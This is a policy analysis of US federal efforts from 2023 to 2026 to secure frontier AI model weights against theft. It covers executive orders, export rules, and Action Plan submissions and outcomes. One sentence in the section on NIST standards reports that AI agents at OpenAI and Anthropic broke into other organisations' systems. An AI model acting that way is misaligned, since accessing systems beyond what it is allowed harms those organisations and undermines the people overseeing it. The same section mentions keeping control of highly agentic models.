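Under the law, an inspector would discover the refusal and give the developer a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a critical failure or 90 for a moderate one. If it still refused, the regulator could treat this as wilful negligence. Using RAND's example penalties, the total fine after *d* days would be:

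fine = $10 million + ($5 million × *d*)

RAND also suggests capping fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%. The developer would reach that cap, $200 million, after 38 days. If it thought the delay to its research would cost more than that, it might prefer to pay. The regulator could put more pressure on the developer by ordering it to stop training or releasing models until it complied. Regulators in other industries rarely use their harshest penalties, though, and officials worried about competition with China might hesitate to stop a leading American lab.

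If the only rule were a condition on federal sales, its effect would depend on who the developer's customers were. A company that sold nothing to the government could ignore it, and criminals could steal from that company instead of its better-protected competitors. A federal supplier could lose its authorisation for sensitive work but might keep some basic contracts, because the lowest tier covers everything from SL1 to SL3. Agencies that depended on the model might also look for a way around the ban, just as some agencies used uncertified cloud services when approvals took too long.

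A consortium could withdraw a developer's certificate and publish the reason. This might worry banks and other cautious customers. But a developer with a very good model could probably afford to leave the consortium, and one that had never joined would have no certificate to lose.

Under self-regulation, the government could offer the developer a briefing on recent attacks and a free test of its defences, but the developer could decline both. Officials might not even know that it had refused to meet SL3. Nevo's sprint would not force the developer to change either, but it would make it harder for the developer to argue that the necessary tools did not exist if Congress later made SL3 compulsory.

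## Federal commitments and rules from 2023 to January 2025

Between July 2023 and January 2025, the Biden administration tried several of these instruments, starting with voluntary promises and ending with licence conditions. Congress passed no new law to support them, so the administration relied on persuasion and existing presidential powers.

### What Anthropic asked for in 2023

At least one developer, Anthropic, wanted binding rules. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, prepared for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 25 July 2023, the company's chief executive argued that frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" when they store their models (Amodei, 2023). He described trained models as part of a supply chain that also includes chips and the machines that make them, and counted theft of a model as a kind of export.

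Amodei worried that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out a biological attack, perhaps with a stolen model. He also thought protecting the supply chain would give the United States enough "breathing room" to impose strict safety rules on its own companies without losing its lead.

A post that Anthropic published the same day was more gradual. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed that many measures begin as voluntary arrangements, and that governments use purchasing rules or regulation to require them later. It recommended two main practices:

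- **Two-party control:** No engineer would have standing access to the most important systems. Anyone who needed to get in would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason.
- **Secure development:** Developers would follow existing standards for secure software, including one from NIST. These produce a record that connects a finished model to the company that built it.

Anthropic thought that purchasing rules could work almost as well as regulation. Many developers train and run their models on American cloud services, so conditions on the cloud companies' federal contracts would affect even developers that sold nothing to the government. A 2021 executive order on cybersecurity offered a precedent, since software companies then invested heavily in secure development to keep their federal contracts. Anthropic also wanted the government to treat AI developers somewhat like banks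 and other critical infrastructure, and to warn them about attackers.

Anthropic was still introducing these practices itself, and rules based on them would probably have cost it less than they cost some competitors. Amodei proposed that NIST oversee tests of models for dangerous abilities, but he did not say who would check a developer's security.

### The July 2023 voluntary commitments

Four days before the hearing, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made a set of commitments at the White House. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had both advocated for the commitments and joined them.

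The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. They would limit access to employees whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. They did not say how strong any of these measures would be. RAND later put the access limits at SL1 and the insider threat programme at SL3.

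The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, so they did not apply to GPT-4. William Saunders testified that security flaws would have let hundreds of OpenAI engineers steal that model. He did not say when these flaws existed, so it is unclear from his testimony whether OpenAI fixed them after making its commitment.

No outsider checked whether the companies kept their commitments, which puts the commitments at step 2 of the scale. They have still outlasted the administration that arranged them. The companies said they would keep to them until regulations covered much the same issues, and no such federal regulation had appeared by autumn 2026. The wording also spread abroad. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* based six of its nine recommended processes on the July 2023 commitments, and developers repeated the one about weights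 at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which RAND reportedly helped to draft. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

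Two of the reporting duties concerned theft and sabotage. A developer had to describe the physical and network security that protected its training process against sophisticated attackers. It also had to say who owned and held the finished weights, and how it protected them. These duties were at step 3 of the scale, because the order set no minimum standard.

The order did not provide for inspectors to check the reports. Few companies would have had much to report at first, because no model on the market in October 2023 was publicly known to have passed the main threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made reporting quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

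Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the government's right to regular information about how developers protected their weights. In 2026, Ro Khanna had to write to five companies to ask about their defences, with no guarantee of a reply.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed in October 2024, gave instructions to federal agencies, not companies. It set a government policy of protecting American AI from foreign spies and helping developers do so where necessary. Intelligence agencies had to identify where foreign actors could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques and other algorithmic insights, so the memorandum gave some attention to protecting knowledge as well as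 model weights.

Developers did not have to do anything. The agencies' research belongs at step 1 and the offer of help at step 2.

Trump left NSM-25 in force for more than 16 months. In June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that the new memorandum was meant to speed up the military and intelligence agencies' use of AI and to protect AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation.

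NSPM-11 kept the idea of helping developers and made it more specific. Defence, energy and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to set up partnerships with "willing" companies. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center, a unit now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The partnerships could include:

- sharing intelligence about threats and helping to vet staff
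- joint exercises in attacking AI systems
- security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and network protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

All of this is optional for developers, like the help in RAND's self-regulation model, so it remains at step 2. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) noted that Trump's executive order on assessing models' cyber abilities, signed three days earlier, was also voluntary.

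NSPM-11 contains a stronger threat, requiring national security agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies concern the AI that the agencies use. They call for secure systems and a guarantee that no supplier can switch off a system the military depends on. A developer could satisfy them and still protect its newest unreleased model badly.

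### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration's most demanding measure was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 13 January 2025, a week before the administration left office. Most of the rule limited exports of AI chips. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

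A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights from the United States to any other country. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explained that the control applied only to certain advanced closed models, those whose weights the developer has not published. The threshold started at 10^26 training operations but would have risen as published models improved, because BIS saw little point in controlling weights when anyone could download an equally good model. For example, if matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, exporting a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer require a licence.

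AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an AI policy database, sets out who could have received the weights. BIS would normally have refused licences for companies based outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those 19 places could have moved weights abroad without a licence, but not to China or other countries under an American arms embargo, and only to data centres that met the rule's security conditions. An American developer would have had to meet those conditions to run its best model in Singapore, but the licence rule did not impose the same conditions on weights kept in the United States.

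That was a large gap, because a hacker or disloyal employee would take the weights without applying for a licence. The rule also let companies based in the 19 places give permanent employees of any nationality access to the weights. This spared developers a severe hiring problem, but it meant that the export control would have done little to stop an insider like Linwei Ding.

The security conditions were more useful against theft. They also applied to companies that wanted "validated end user" status, which would have let them import large numbers of chips for approved data centres without a separate licence for each shipment. The main conditions were:

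| Area | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| General security | Meet the controls that federal agencies expect of their most sensitive cloud services, plus nine more from NIST's catalogue |
| Buildings | Have no windows in the main server areas, and use either roving guards or alarms with a 15-minute response |
| Weights | Store them on machines that no other organisation used, and limit the data that could leave through each connection |
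| Staff | Vet everyone with unescorted access, exclude people who had worked for governments, militaries or spy agencies in embargoed countries, and run an insider-threat programme |

The limit on outgoing data resembled one of RAND's measures for SL4, although BIS did not require companies to enforce it in hardware. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface there. For weights of two terabytes, the corresponding speed is:

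rate = 2 × 10^12 bytes / 15.8 million seconds

This is about 127 kilobytes a second. A busy customer-facing service could easily exceed that, so it would have needed the narrow interface, but a slow maintenance connection might not have.

An accredited outside assessor would have had to confirm each year that the data centre met the general security controls. BIS could also have audited records and facilities, and a company that broke the rules could have lost its status or access to chips. Despite these checks, the rule belongs at step 4 of the scale because companies could have avoided the security conditions by keeping their weights and new chips at home.

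No company had to comply with the rule before it was dropped. FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which reproduces the start of the rule, lists 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date and 15 January 2026 as the date for the main security conditions. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole rule. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

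### Industry's objections and the replies

Companies that sold chips and cloud services objected most strongly to the limits on chips. Most countries outside the 18 partners would have had a default allowance of 790 million units of processing performance from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Microsoft complained that the rule would treat friendly countries such as Switzerland and Poland as second-class partners. Oracle warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Defenders of the rule answered that Chinese chipmakers could not yet produce enough advanced chips to replace American ones.

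BIS also made exceptions to the allowance. Approved data centre operators had separate and much larger limits, and customers could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Governments could have doubled their countries' allowance by giving security assurances. These exceptions helped many buyers but complicated the rule, and industry also complained about that complexity.

Nvidia also accused the administration of drafting the rule in secret. BIS put the rule into legal effect before asking for comments, though companies had 120 days to comment before they had to comply. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) said the rule came out of a broad process among government agencies, but that is no substitute for public consultation. Anthropic, however, supported the rule and wanted parts of it to be stricter.

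The Trump administration largely took the critics' side. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that BIS also blamed the rule for burdening companies and damaging diplomatic relations. The diplomatic complaint fits the chip allowances better than the rules for storing weights, but both were in the same document, so rescinding it removed the security conditions too.

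### The weakness of executive action

The administration's reliance on executive power let it act quickly, but left most of its measures at the mercy of the next president.

| Measure | Whom it bound | Who checked developers' security | Step | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Nobody legally, though companies signed them | Nobody | 2 | Still in place |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers above the training threshold | Commerce received reports, but the order set up no inspections | 3 | Trump revoked it after less than 15 months |
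| NSM-25 | Federal agencies | Nobody | 1 and 2 | Trump replaced it after about 19 months |
| Diffusion rule | Exporters of weights and operators that wanted approved status | Outside assessors and BIS | 4 | BIS dropped it after four months |

The measures that required the least from companies lasted longest. Four cases are only weak evidence of a pattern, and Trump had other reasons to reject his predecessor's policies. Still, companies have little reason to oppose an offer of help, which may be why a version of that offer remained in NSPM-11.

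Timing also hurt the diffusion rule. Giving companies a year to meet the main security conditions was reasonable, because they needed time to alter buildings and vet staff. But the rule was issued in Biden's last week in office, so whether those conditions took effect depended on his successor. The 2021 cybersecurity order came early in Biden's term, which gave software companies time to invest in complying. Companies that have already rebuilt their systems are less likely to undo the work if the requirement is dropped.

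A law would be harder to remove than an executive rule, because repeal needs both chambers of Congress and usually the president. Congress can also provide money, which presidential memoranda cannot, so the partnerships in NSPM-11 depend on what agencies can afford from their existing budgets. But a law can lapse, as the chemical plant programme did in 2023, and an administration that dislikes it can enforce it weakly. Executive rules are easier to bring back. The diffusion rule relied on a 2018 export control law that is still in force, so a later administration could use that law to control model weights again without waiting for Congress.

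## Lab security in submissions to the 2025 AI Action Plan

President Trump told his staff to write an AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's AI order. The White House then invited the public to suggest policies, so safety groups and developers could submit ideas on lab security to an administration that had just ended the earlier reporting requirements. Most respondents who discussed lab security wanted federal agencies to help developers, and some wanted to attach conditions to that help.

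### The request for information

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its request for information on 6 February and accepted comments until 15 March. It ran the request through the National Science Foundation and NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. The published comments number 10,068, according to NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

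Submissions could address almost any AI policy. The law firm Pillsbury listed cybersecurity and national security among the possible topics, along with data privacy, regulation and international collaboration. Officials said they wanted actions that would sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, so anyone who proposed a security mandate would have to persuade them that the burden was necessary.

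A request for comments is at step 1 of the scale of commitment. Officials did not have to adopt any of the suggestions, although they said they would also consider them when updating the national plan for AI research.

### Seven submissions compared

Two of the submissions compared here came from industry. Anthropic (2025) wrote on its own behalf, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote on behalf of its members, which were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

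The other five came from policy groups. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) focused on data centres, research and export controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) made 26 recommendations, two of them about protecting labs from espionage. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) covered lab security at greater length, under the heading of supply chain security. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) made outside audits of advanced AI its first priority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing American AI Leadership* ranged from explaining how AI models work to recruiting teachers.

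The table codes each submission on four questions. The last two columns count only proposals about how developers protect their models, so they leave out export controls and tests for dangerous abilities. CAIP's row is based on its executive summary and press release.

| Organisation | Names theft of models or weights? | Sets a target level? | Says which agency should act? | Asks for anything binding? |
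|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Yes | SL4, for a government pilot | Defense Department, NIST and others | Conditions on federal help with data centres |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Yes | SL4 and SL5, for NIST standards | NIST, Homeland Security, intelligence agencies | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes | No | NSA, FBI, CISA | Conditions on sensitive contracts and federal leases |
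| Center for AI Policy | No | No | No, only "security agencies" in general | Mandatory audits |
| Federation of American Scientists | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | NIST, Energy Department, intelligence agencies | Conditions on systems that serve federal agencies |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No | No | No |

Four of the seven organisations mentioned theft and named agencies to deal with it. Two set a target security level. Four asked for binding requirements, but three of these wanted them as conditions on contracts or other federal help (step 4), which a company could avoid by turning down the help.

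IFP is the only one of the seven with a positive answer in every column, but its SL4 target was for a cluster that the Defense Department would run, while its conditions on companies relied on older security standards. None of the seven asked the government to make private developers meet SL4 or SL5.

This non-random sample makes up less than 0.1% of the comments and consists of organisations already active in AI policy, so the counts cannot show how common the subject was overall. Reading a random sample of about 400 comments would give the share that mentioned stolen models to within about five percentage points. Searching for the word "security" would give a misleading answer. For example, the Federation of American Scientists devoted a section to secure and trustworthy AI, with proposals on privacy, incident reporting and biological threats, but did not discuss the theft of models.

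### The argument from export controls

The organisations that mentioned model theft linked it to a policy the administration already supported, keeping advanced chips out of China. Anthropic argued that a frontier model is the product of computing power that the United States has denied to certain countries, so stealing one would give such a country some of the benefit of the restricted chips. IAPS expected the controls to make theft more attractive, because a state that cannot buy enough chips to develop its own models has more reason to steal one.

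Both arguments are reasonable, but the first is easy to overstate, since a thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. IAPS cited an estimate that AI companies use 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models for users. By that estimate, stealing the weights would spare a country much of the cost of developing a model but not the larger cost of offering it to millions of people. The controls would matter less to an intelligence agency that wanted the model for a few hacking operations.

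IFP also described the competitive disadvantage of being the only careful company as a market failure, which the government could fix by changing companies' commercial incentives.

### Intelligence sharing and security clearances

Two organisations, Anthropic and IAPS, wanted the government to tell developers more about who was trying to steal from them. Anthropic proposed two channels, one classified and one unclassified, modelled on the information-sharing centres through which companies that run critical infrastructure warn each other about attacks. Developers would report foreign misuse of their models as well as ordinary hacking. Anthropic also wanted intelligence agencies to make rival countries' AI programmes a top collection priority and to monitor them with developers and the Five Eyes allies (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand).

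Anthropic asked the government to process security clearances for industry professionals faster, because the classified channel would be of little use to a company whose security staff lacked them. These clearances would let a few specialists hear secret warnings, but they would not reveal whether a researcher or engineer who handles model weights was working for a foreign government. IFP's request for federal help with "personnel screening" came closer to addressing that problem.

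IAPS proposed that the government first run a pilot for AI developers, modelled on the Energy Department's CRISP or CISA's CyberSentry, and extend it to other computing companies if it worked. Developers would also receive classified briefings. IAPS wanted the government to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with the Department of Homeland Security responsible for helping it. The sector would include chipmakers and cloud companies, because an attacker might reach a developer through one of its suppliers.

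CAIP similarly wanted the government to recognise frontier AI as essential infrastructure, but its reason was to let officials collect data on cyber incidents. Officials would need two lists of incidents to estimate how many intrusions go undetected, and this data could supply one of them.

Sharing intelligence is probably the easiest of the proposals to adopt, because it gives companies something they want and does not require them to change anything. The lack of any requirement is also its main weakness, since a developer might learn that a foreign agency was trying to recruit its staff and still let hundreds of people access its model weights.

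### NIST standards for training clusters

Anthropic and IAPS both wanted NIST to write new security standards. Anthropic asked for "next-generation" cyber and physical standards for the computing clusters that train and run models. It also wanted technical standards for confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures. IAPS asked for standards equivalent to RAND's SL4 and SL5 for model weights, and for standards covering algorithms and training data.

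If officials told NIST only to improve on existing practice, it could consult the companies and produce a standard close to what they already did. A request for SL4 would require a standard that could stop an ordinary operation by a leading state's intelligence agency. Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the level open, but it may have preferred to do so because it would have had to meet the standard itself.

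IAPS also wanted the government to pay for research on whatever technology SL4 and SL5 still lacked. IFP listed some of the gaps. Nvidia's latest chips offered confidential computing for a single rack of servers, but it was not yet robust enough for an entire cluster. Leading chips were also very vulnerable to physical attack and could leak information through the electromagnetic signals they gave off. IFP proposed a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that would not slow the chips down much.

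NIST standards are voluntary unless someone else requires them. Anthropic suggested requiring them through procurement rules for systems that support federal agencies, which would move the standards from step 2 of the scale to step 4. But a developer could apply the rules only to the machines that served its government customers and protect its newest unreleased model less well. IAPS wanted the government to prepare systems and standards in advance, so that officials could respond quickly if AI became more dangerous. It did not propose a way to make developers follow the standards.

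Anthropic's final request on lab security was for the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study what extra security might be needed to keep control of "highly agentic models", which can carry out long tasks on their own. This probably seemed a lower priority than preventing theft in March 2025, but it has become much more pressing since AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

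### Break-in tests by intelligence agencies

ARI wanted the NSA, the FBI and CISA to help developers strengthen their defences. To check those defences, intelligence agencies would offer each frontier developer regular penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in. The tests would generally be voluntary, but mandatory for developers that wanted defence contracts or other sensitive government work, or that leased a federal site for a data centre. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would then help the company fix any weaknesses the testers found.

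This is the most concrete proposal for checking security in any of the seven submissions, and it could reveal weaknesses that a checklist would miss. ARI did not say what would happen if a company failed the test and did not fix the weaknesses, so officials would have to write deadlines and penalties into the contracts or leases. They would also need enough testers, when CISA was losing some of its own.

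ARI supported its claim that labs' defences were "woefully inadequate" by citing a 2024 letter by William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI employees who had signed the Right to Warn letter. The claim therefore rests on two insiders who had left the company about a year before the submission. The tests would have produced newer and better evidence.

### Security conditions on help with data centres

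IFP made the most ambitious proposal. It wanted the government to create "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, each needing as much power as several nuclear plants produce. Suitable sites would include federal land and retired coal plants. An official in charge of AI infrastructure would coordinate the work.

The government would speed up environmental permits, help finance new power plants, and use the Defense Production Act to give data centre projects priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers. In return, companies would have to protect their facilities well enough to resist foreign governments. Biden had used the same law to make developers report on their security.

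IFP proposed starting with existing standards, including the strictest level of the Defense Department's rules for contractors and the controls for the most sensitive federal cloud services. It acknowledged that these were incomplete and not designed for AI, so it also proposed that government specialists help companies directly with building design, staff screening, monitoring, suppliers and penetration tests.

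A company would have a reason to accept the conditions if:

months saved × value of each month > cost of the extra security

As a hypothetical example, if federal help opened a data centre six months early and each month was worth $300 million to the company, it would gain $1.8 billion. It could then spend several hundred million dollars on security and still have a large net gain. Being the only careful company would also be less of a disadvantage, because that company would get its data centre running first.

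IFP's bargain works only if companies cannot get the government's help, mainly with energy, without accepting the security conditions. Just Security, an online publication that summarised several of the submissions, reported that OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, also proposed special zones with faster permits, tax incentives and partial exemptions from environmental review. Its short summary mentions no security conditions in either proposal, but may have left them out. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, with quicker permits and possibly the use of federal property, and did not tie this help to security.

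IFP's five-gigawatt threshold for its zones would have covered the sites where frontier models are trained, since Anthropic expected that training a single one would need about that much power by 2027. But companies also copy finished weights to smaller data centres that run the model for customers. A thief needs only one copy and could try to steal it from a site outside the zone, unless the company had to protect the weights wherever it kept them.

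Even so, IFP's conditions would have filled a gap in Biden's diffusion rule, which let developers avoid its security requirements by keeping their weights and new chips in the United States. IAPS asked agencies and companies to prepare a strategy for protecting American AI data centres abroad, including baseline security requirements.

IFP wanted the Defense Department to build the first SL4 cluster as a pilot, test access controls and monitoring there, and share what it learned. IFP wrote that no AI training data centre had reached SL4 and that one probably could within a few years. The pilot is more modest than Sella Nevo's proposal for an SL5 sprint, which IFP also published. It would make SL4 cheaper for companies to adopt, but it would not protect their models until they adopted it.

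### Mandates

Developers and safety groups did not always take opposite sides on whether requirements should be mandatory. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) made the strongest demand, calling for outside audits of all advanced AI systems. If auditors had to check each company's protection of its model weights against a legal standard, this would reach step 6 of the scale. But CAIP's executive summary focuses on unreliable models, help for terrorists and loss of control, and does not mention stolen weights. A government could adopt the audits and examine only how models behave.

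IAPS, another safety group, asked for less compulsion on lab security than Anthropic did, but it supported binding rules on other subjects, such as wider export controls and a requirement that cloud companies report on their Chinese customers. Elsewhere, it has proposed that developers report to regulators on the risks of models they use internally. The table therefore records what organisations chose to ask of this administration, which may be less than they wanted.

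In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked senators for binding cybersecurity standards. In 2025 the company asked the government to "partner with industry leaders" and to create incentives through procurement. The tone changed more than the policy, since Anthropic had also suggested purchasing rules in 2023. The company still wrote that the government should eventually require developers to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks.

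Other developers focused more on avoiding rules. According to Just Security, OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department as a single point of contact, and both OpenAI and Google wanted federal law to override state AI rules. Google also opposed mandatory disclosures that might reveal trade secrets or a model's design, because they could help people get around its safeguards. A badly written disclosure duty (step 3) could indeed help thieves work out where to look. Confidential reports to a regulator would mostly avoid this problem if the regulator could keep them secure.

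The Frontier Model Forum asked for better methods of testing AI, more government expertise, and voluntary tests before and after a model's release. It mentioned its own work on securing frontier models but requested nothing specific to prevent theft. A week earlier, Anthropic, one of its members, had submitted eight requests on lab security, the most detailed proposals from a developer. The Forum may have asked for less because an industry body has to find positions that all its members can accept.

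ARI and CSET both wanted protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. ARI recommended copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's system for confidential reports, and argued that the protection should cover reports of dangerous activities that were not clearly illegal.

### Open models

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives everyone what lab security is supposed to protect. A policy can therefore support both stronger security for closed models and the release of open ones only if someone decides which models are too dangerous to publish.

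IFP proposed that models with abilities that greatly favoured attackers, in areas like cybersecurity and biotechnology, stay protected, and that the government actively support open publication of the rest. The government would offer prizes for American open models and host some of them for free on a national research computing service. IFP pointed out that governments and infrastructure companies value open models because they can run and modify them on their own machines, and it worried that Chinese models might otherwise become the usual choice.

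The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, opposed restrictions on open models more firmly. It argued that imposing them at that point "would not improve public safety or further national security", as quoted by Just Security, and would hand leadership to foreign rivals. CDT preferred voluntary standards for safe development. CSET also supported open models, because they let smaller organisations build on work they could not afford to do.

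CDT and IFP could have agreed about most of the models available in early 2025. They would disagree over a future model with dangerous abilities, and over how much evidence the government should need before asking a company to keep the weights private. Anthropic described a possible test of this disagreement in DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's bad intentions were obvious. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test such models quickly, and to restrict exports of certain weights. It did not ask for a ban on publishing weights, and it did not think R1 itself was a direct national security danger.

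Quick tests would help only if they came before publication, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. IFP wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to study unreleased American models, using technical information from their developers, and to advise national security officials. But it did not say whether developers would have to wait for the results, or who could stop them from publishing. This left open the possibility that a company could protect a model at SL4 throughout development and then publish the weights.

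## What the AI Action Plan adopted

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after it stopped taking comments. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a progress review by the Wilson Center, a think tank, counts 103 recommendations in the plan. Only one directly concerns helping AI developers protect their technology. The other security recommendations mostly deal with the government's own data centres, critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities, or attacks on AI systems already in use.

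### The security provisions

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three principles that apply to the whole plan, and one is to prevent advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". The other two concern American workers and ideological bias. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction, which sets out all three principles.

The passage closest to lab security is headed "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". According to the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI and the intelligence agencies should collaborate with leading developers to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations" from hackers, insiders "and others". The White House did not specify what help the agencies should offer, and developers can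 decline it, so the passage is at step 2 of the scale of commitment.

The White House was more demanding about data centres for military and intelligence use. It said these must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of the attackers that SL5 should stop. It recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, written with industry, and wider use of classified computing by agencies. Neither recommendation is to build a data centre, although the heading begins with "Build".

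DHS would set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread warnings about threats. Anthropic had suggested such centres as a model, but the AI-ISAC would serve "U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", and the White House did not add AI developers to those sectors. DHS would also publish guidance on weaknesses specific to AI, and agencies would tell companies about any they knew of. This information could help a hospital that uses an AI tool, but a developer needs to know when a foreign agency is trying to recruit its engineers.

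The recommendations on secure design mostly concern AI that the government uses. They address data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and inputs designed to mislead a trained model. The Defense Department would refine its existing AI frameworks, and the Director of National Intelligence would publish a standard for checking that AI systems are reliable. These measures could make sabotage harder, but they would not stop someone from copying a model.

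The White House also wanted to keep foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of the computers, power supplies and telecommunications that support American AI, and included this among the plan's measures to speed up data centre construction. This partly addresses Gladstone AI's warning about Chinese components in data centres.

The plan mentions model weights only in its passage on open models, as something researchers need access to. None of its security recommendations sets a security level, a deadline or a budget, so an agency could claim to have followed the clause on developers after a few meetings with them.

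Elsewhere in the plan, the White House proposed stronger measures that put conditions on federal money, the kind of commitment at step 4. It wanted agencies to buy advanced language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It also wanted every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Anthropic, IFP and ARI had suggested similar conditions for lab security, but the White House did not include them.

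### Requests compared with the text

The table compares the plan with the main requests in the March 2025 submissions. "Weaker form" means the White House addressed the subject but omitted the specific measure or requirement. A match does not show that officials got the idea from a submission.

| Request | Who asked | Outcome | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence on rival AI programmes | Anthropic | Adopted | Agencies collect and distribute such intelligence |
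| Support open models | IFP, CSET | Adopted | Easier access to computing power, help for small firms |
| Warn developers about threats | Anthropic, IAPS | Weaker form | An AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure, unspecified collaboration with developers |
| Help developers strengthen their defences | ARI, IFP | Weaker form | The same collaboration, with no list of services |
| Attach security conditions to help with data centres | IFP, ARI | Weaker form | A ban on adversaries' technology, nothing on theft |
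| Set baseline security for American data centres abroad | IAPS | Weaker form | Export deals must meet American security requirements, which the plan does not define |
| Run a pilot cluster at SL4 | IFP | Weaker form | Standards for secure government data centres, but no pilot |
| Write NIST standards for AI computing clusters | Anthropic, IAPS | Government systems only | Standards for military and intelligence data centres |
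| Put lab security into federal contracts | Anthropic, ARI | Absent | Contract conditions on ideological bias |
| Have intelligence agencies test developers' defences | ARI | Absent | A hackathon in which academics test AI systems, not company networks |
| Keep the most dangerous models closed | IFP | Absent | Developers decide what to publish |
| Speed up security clearances for company staff | Anthropic | Absent | No provision |
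| Treat frontier AI as critical infrastructure | IAPS, CAIP | Absent | No provision |
| Require outside audits | CAIP | Absent | No provision |
| Protect whistleblowers | ARI, CSET | Absent | No provision |

The White House mostly adopted requests that assigned work to agencies and left out those that would have imposed obligations on companies. This fits its promise to avoid burdensome requirements, but that promise does not explain why it also left out faster security clearances, which Anthropic had requested and which would have placed no burden on developers.

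The phrase about the most capable nation-state attackers may be the plan's most useful concession to advocates. It commits the White House in principle to the level of protection that IAPS wanted NIST to define, but only for the government's own work. Private developers could later adopt the same standards, and agencies could require them of the developers they buy from.

### Open models and closed ones

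The White House wanted the government to create "a supportive environment" for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It argued that startups can use these models without depending on one supplier, that businesses can run them without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and that researchers need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also saw a strategic benefit if American open models became the usual choice worldwide. Caleb Withers wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that Chinese open-weight models were then more capable and more widely used than American ones, and he agreed that catching up should be the priority.

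The plan's support for open-weight models is consistent with protecting closed ones if the aim is to respect the developer's choice. The White House wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". Developers exercise that right when they publish their weights, and they lose it if the weights are stolen.

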